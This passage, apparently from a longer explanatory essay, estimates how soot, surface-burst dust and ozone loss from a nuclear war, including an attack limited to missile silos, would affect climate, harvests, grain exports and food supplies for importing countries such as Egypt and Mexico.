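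Reisner's group simulated the fires in detail and deliberately overestimated the soot by assuming that all of the carbon in the fuel became soot. Even so, 100 explosions produced only 3.7 Tg. The National Academies note that with realistic soot measurements, the effect on the world's climate in that study would probably have been too small to notice. Reisner's group also found that fires among standing buildings were much more intense than fires in rubble and sent more soot high into the atmosphere.

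Toon's figures could be closer to the truth for some cities, because burning oil makes far more than 20 grams of soot per kilogram and modern cities contain a lot of fuel and plastic. Also, if a fire is too weak to push smoke into the stratosphere, the smoke can still rise there when the sun heats it. Direct evidence is scarce. SCOPE, an international scientific committee that reviewed the subject in the 1980s, found no measurements of the smoke from Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

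The dispute over soot matters most for smaller wars. If burning cities made 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram instead of 20, the 150 Tg war would produce about 58 Tg, still more than the 47 Tg that led to 2.5 billion deaths in the famine study. The same change would cut the soot from a 5 Tg war to about 2 Tg, which might do little harm.

The National Academies also have not settled what a war against nuclear forces would do to the climate. Their committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model but did not calculate the effects on climate or food. The largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, of which 1,600 explode outside urban areas, many of them against military targets such as silos. The other 400 explode in or next to urban areas, so the scenario is not silo-only, and those 400 could produce most of the soot.

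### Dust from surface bursts

In a silo-only war, dust deserves more attention than smoke because the attack would use so many surface bursts. The heavier particles come down as local fallout, but the finest, less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, can stay in the stratosphere and scatter sunlight back into space.

In the 1980s, scientists expected this dust to have a serious effect. Turco and colleagues wrote that dust and smoke together could cause freezing temperatures on land. Tarter and colleagues estimated that an all-out war with about 2,500 megatons of surface bursts would put 50 to 75 Tg of fine particles into the stratosphere. These particles, together with nitrogen dioxide from the fireballs, would reduce the sunlight reaching the lower atmosphere by about 15 percent after a few weeks, 9 percent after four months and 2 percent after a year. The interiors of continents might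 cool by as much as 5°C.

Near the missile fields, the effect would briefly be much stronger. Tarter and colleagues calculated that dust would block nearly all sunlight over a few million square kilometres for two or three days. For comparison, the United States covers a little under ten million square kilometres.

Researchers have worried less about dust since then, mainly because today's smaller warheads make lower clouds, which carry less dust into the stratosphere. Dust also absorbs much less sunlight than soot, so the sun does not lift it higher. The National Academies estimate that their 2,000-warhead scenario would put 5 to 12.5 Tg of fine dust into the stratosphere. The amount of fallout in the lower stratosphere halves in about ten months, and dust should behave similarly.

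These figures allow a rough estimate for the attack that Philippe simulated, which uses 360 megatons, all at the surface:

- **From the Livermore figures:** 360 megatons is about 14 percent of 2,500, which gives 7 to 11 Tg of dust.
- **From the National Academies' figures:** If the 930 low bursts outside cities use the largest weapons in that part of the scenario, they total 660 megatons. Scaling down to 360 gives about 3 to 7 Tg.

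Fourteen percent of the 5°C Livermore cooling is about 0.7°C. The actual cooling could be somewhat greater, because the first few teragrams of dust block more light per tonne than later ones do. It could also be smaller, because clouds from 800-kiloton explosions carry less dust into the stratosphere than those from multi-megaton ones, and because 5°C was the most that Tarter and colleagues expected anywhere. Two warheads on each silo would roughly double the dust.

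The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put more fine particles into the stratosphere than a silo attack would under this estimate. It cooled the Earth by about half a degree and did not cause a global famine. The larger eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815 both led to severe famines, though at a time when most countries could not import much food.

Cooling of about half a degree would shorten the growing season where it is already short, such as in Canada and northern Kazakhstan. The 5 Tg war in the famine study cools cropland by up to 1.5°C and reduces the crop by 7 percent, so dust from a silo attack might reduce one world harvest by a few percent at most. That would raise food prices but would not by itself leave the world short of food.

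The fireballs would also make nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Tarter and colleagues expected 4,700 megatons of large explosions to reduce the Northern Hemisphere's ozone by 30 to 35 percent, and the worst "ozone holes" to come from explosions over missile fields. By simple proportion, 360 megatons would destroy 2 or 3 percent. The loss might be larger over North America for a few days or weeks, but it would be too small and brief to threaten harvests elsewhere.

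### What if the grain ships stopped?

The United States matters much more to the world's maize supply than to its wheat supply, and Russia is the largest wheat exporter. Amounts in the table are in millions of tonnes per season. The shares are approximate because trade varies from year to year.

| | World trade | American exports | Russian exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | About 200 | 84 (about 40%) | Less than 5 (about 2%) |
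| Wheat | About 215 | About 20 (about 10%) | 40 (almost 20%) |

If fallout destroyed a tenth of the American harvest and the whole loss came out of exports, the world would lose about 40 million tonnes of maize and 4 million tonnes of wheat. The lost maize would be a fifth of the maize traded between countries, but the two crops together would be only about 2 percent of the world's maize and wheat harvest. Other exporters, such as Brazil and Argentina, could replace part of the loss within a season.

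A complete stop of exports would be much more serious. If the United States exported no maize or wheat for a season, importers would lose about 104 million tonnes, enough to meet the energy needs of roughly 450 million people. If an exchange of attacks on silos also stopped Russian exports, the loss would be almost 150 million tonnes, or about 7 percent of the world's maize and wheat. Most of this grain would still be in American and Russian stores, but importers could not get it.

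The world's stocks of maize and wheat would be of limited help, because China holds more than half of them. Without the Chinese, American and Russian stocks, about 170 million tonnes remain, only a little more than the lost exports. Mills and feed companies need some of it to keep working between harvests.

The United States could stop exporting grain for reasons that have little to do with crop damage. The government might ban exports to reassure the public, insurers might refuse to cover ships, or railway workers might stay at home. Much of the grain that leaves through Washington and Oregon for Asia travels by rail across Montana and North Dakota, close to the silos. Most American maize exports leave through the Gulf of Mexico, far from the silos, and could resume sooner. A stoppage of a month or two would delay the grain but need not deprive importers of a whole season's supply.

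Panic in other countries could add to the shortage. In 2008, rice prices roughly tripled within a few months after India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales, although there was no large failure of the world's rice crop. After a nuclear war, governments would have a much stronger reason to restrict food exports.

#### Which importers are most exposed?

Mexico is the largest buyer of American maize and gets nearly all of its imported maize from the United States. Japan, South Korea and Colombia also buy large amounts. Most of this maize feeds animals, so these countries would first run short of meat, eggs and milk. Mexicans make their tortillas mainly from white maize grown in Mexico.

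Countries that depend on Russian wheat have less room to adjust, because their people eat it directly. Egypt imports about half or more of its wheat, and most of those imports have come from Russia in recent years. Bangladesh, Sudan and Yemen are also exposed, and war or poverty have already left many people in Sudan and Yemen hungry. When Xia and colleagues modelled an end to all food trade, African and Middle Eastern countries were among those that suffered severely.

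An attack on China's silos would not take much grain off the world market, because China imports more grain than it exports. If fallout ruined its wheat, China could buy more grain abroad, though its reserves are large enough that it would not need to.

If all trade stopped, roughly 350 million people would lack food. That number is a useful upper limit for the effect of lost exports. If only the United States and Russia stopped exporting, about a third of the traded maize and wheat would be lost, and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and the European Union could still sell theirs. The number of deaths would depend largely on whether they did and on who could afford to buy. Even in 2020, when the world produced more than enough food for everyone, between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished.

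### Eating the animals' grain

The quickest way to find more food for people is to feed less of it to animals. Xia and colleagues calculated that after the 5 Tg war, the calories available worldwide would fall by 8 percent if farmers kept feeding animals as usual, but would rise to 13.5 percent above normal if people ate half of the feed crops instead. The United States would do especially well because it grows so much maize for animals. Its supply would fall by 11 percent in the first case and rise by 71 percent in the second.

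People have adapted to crop failures before. After Tambora erupted, crops failed in New England in 1816, the "year without a summer". Farmers sold livestock they could not feed, and people began eating fish they had thought unpalatable.

Eating feed crops could not make up for the food lost in the worst wars, because those crops would fail too. After the 150 Tg war, world calories fall by 81 percent with normal livestock farming and by 77 percent if people eat half the feed. But in the 47 Tg war there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the feed crops, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Xia and colleagues did not model moving farms to warmer places, or foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria. These could save many lives after a large war, though people might not be able to produce enough in time.

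A silo-only war would need much smaller changes. Farmers in the European Union feed roughly 40 million tonnes of wheat to animals in a typical year, about as much as Russia exports. If they used other feed or kept fewer animals, that wheat could replace the lost Russian supply, although some of it makes poor bread. Egypt would still have to outbid European farmers for it, and Sudan and Yemen would probably need someone else to pay for their share.
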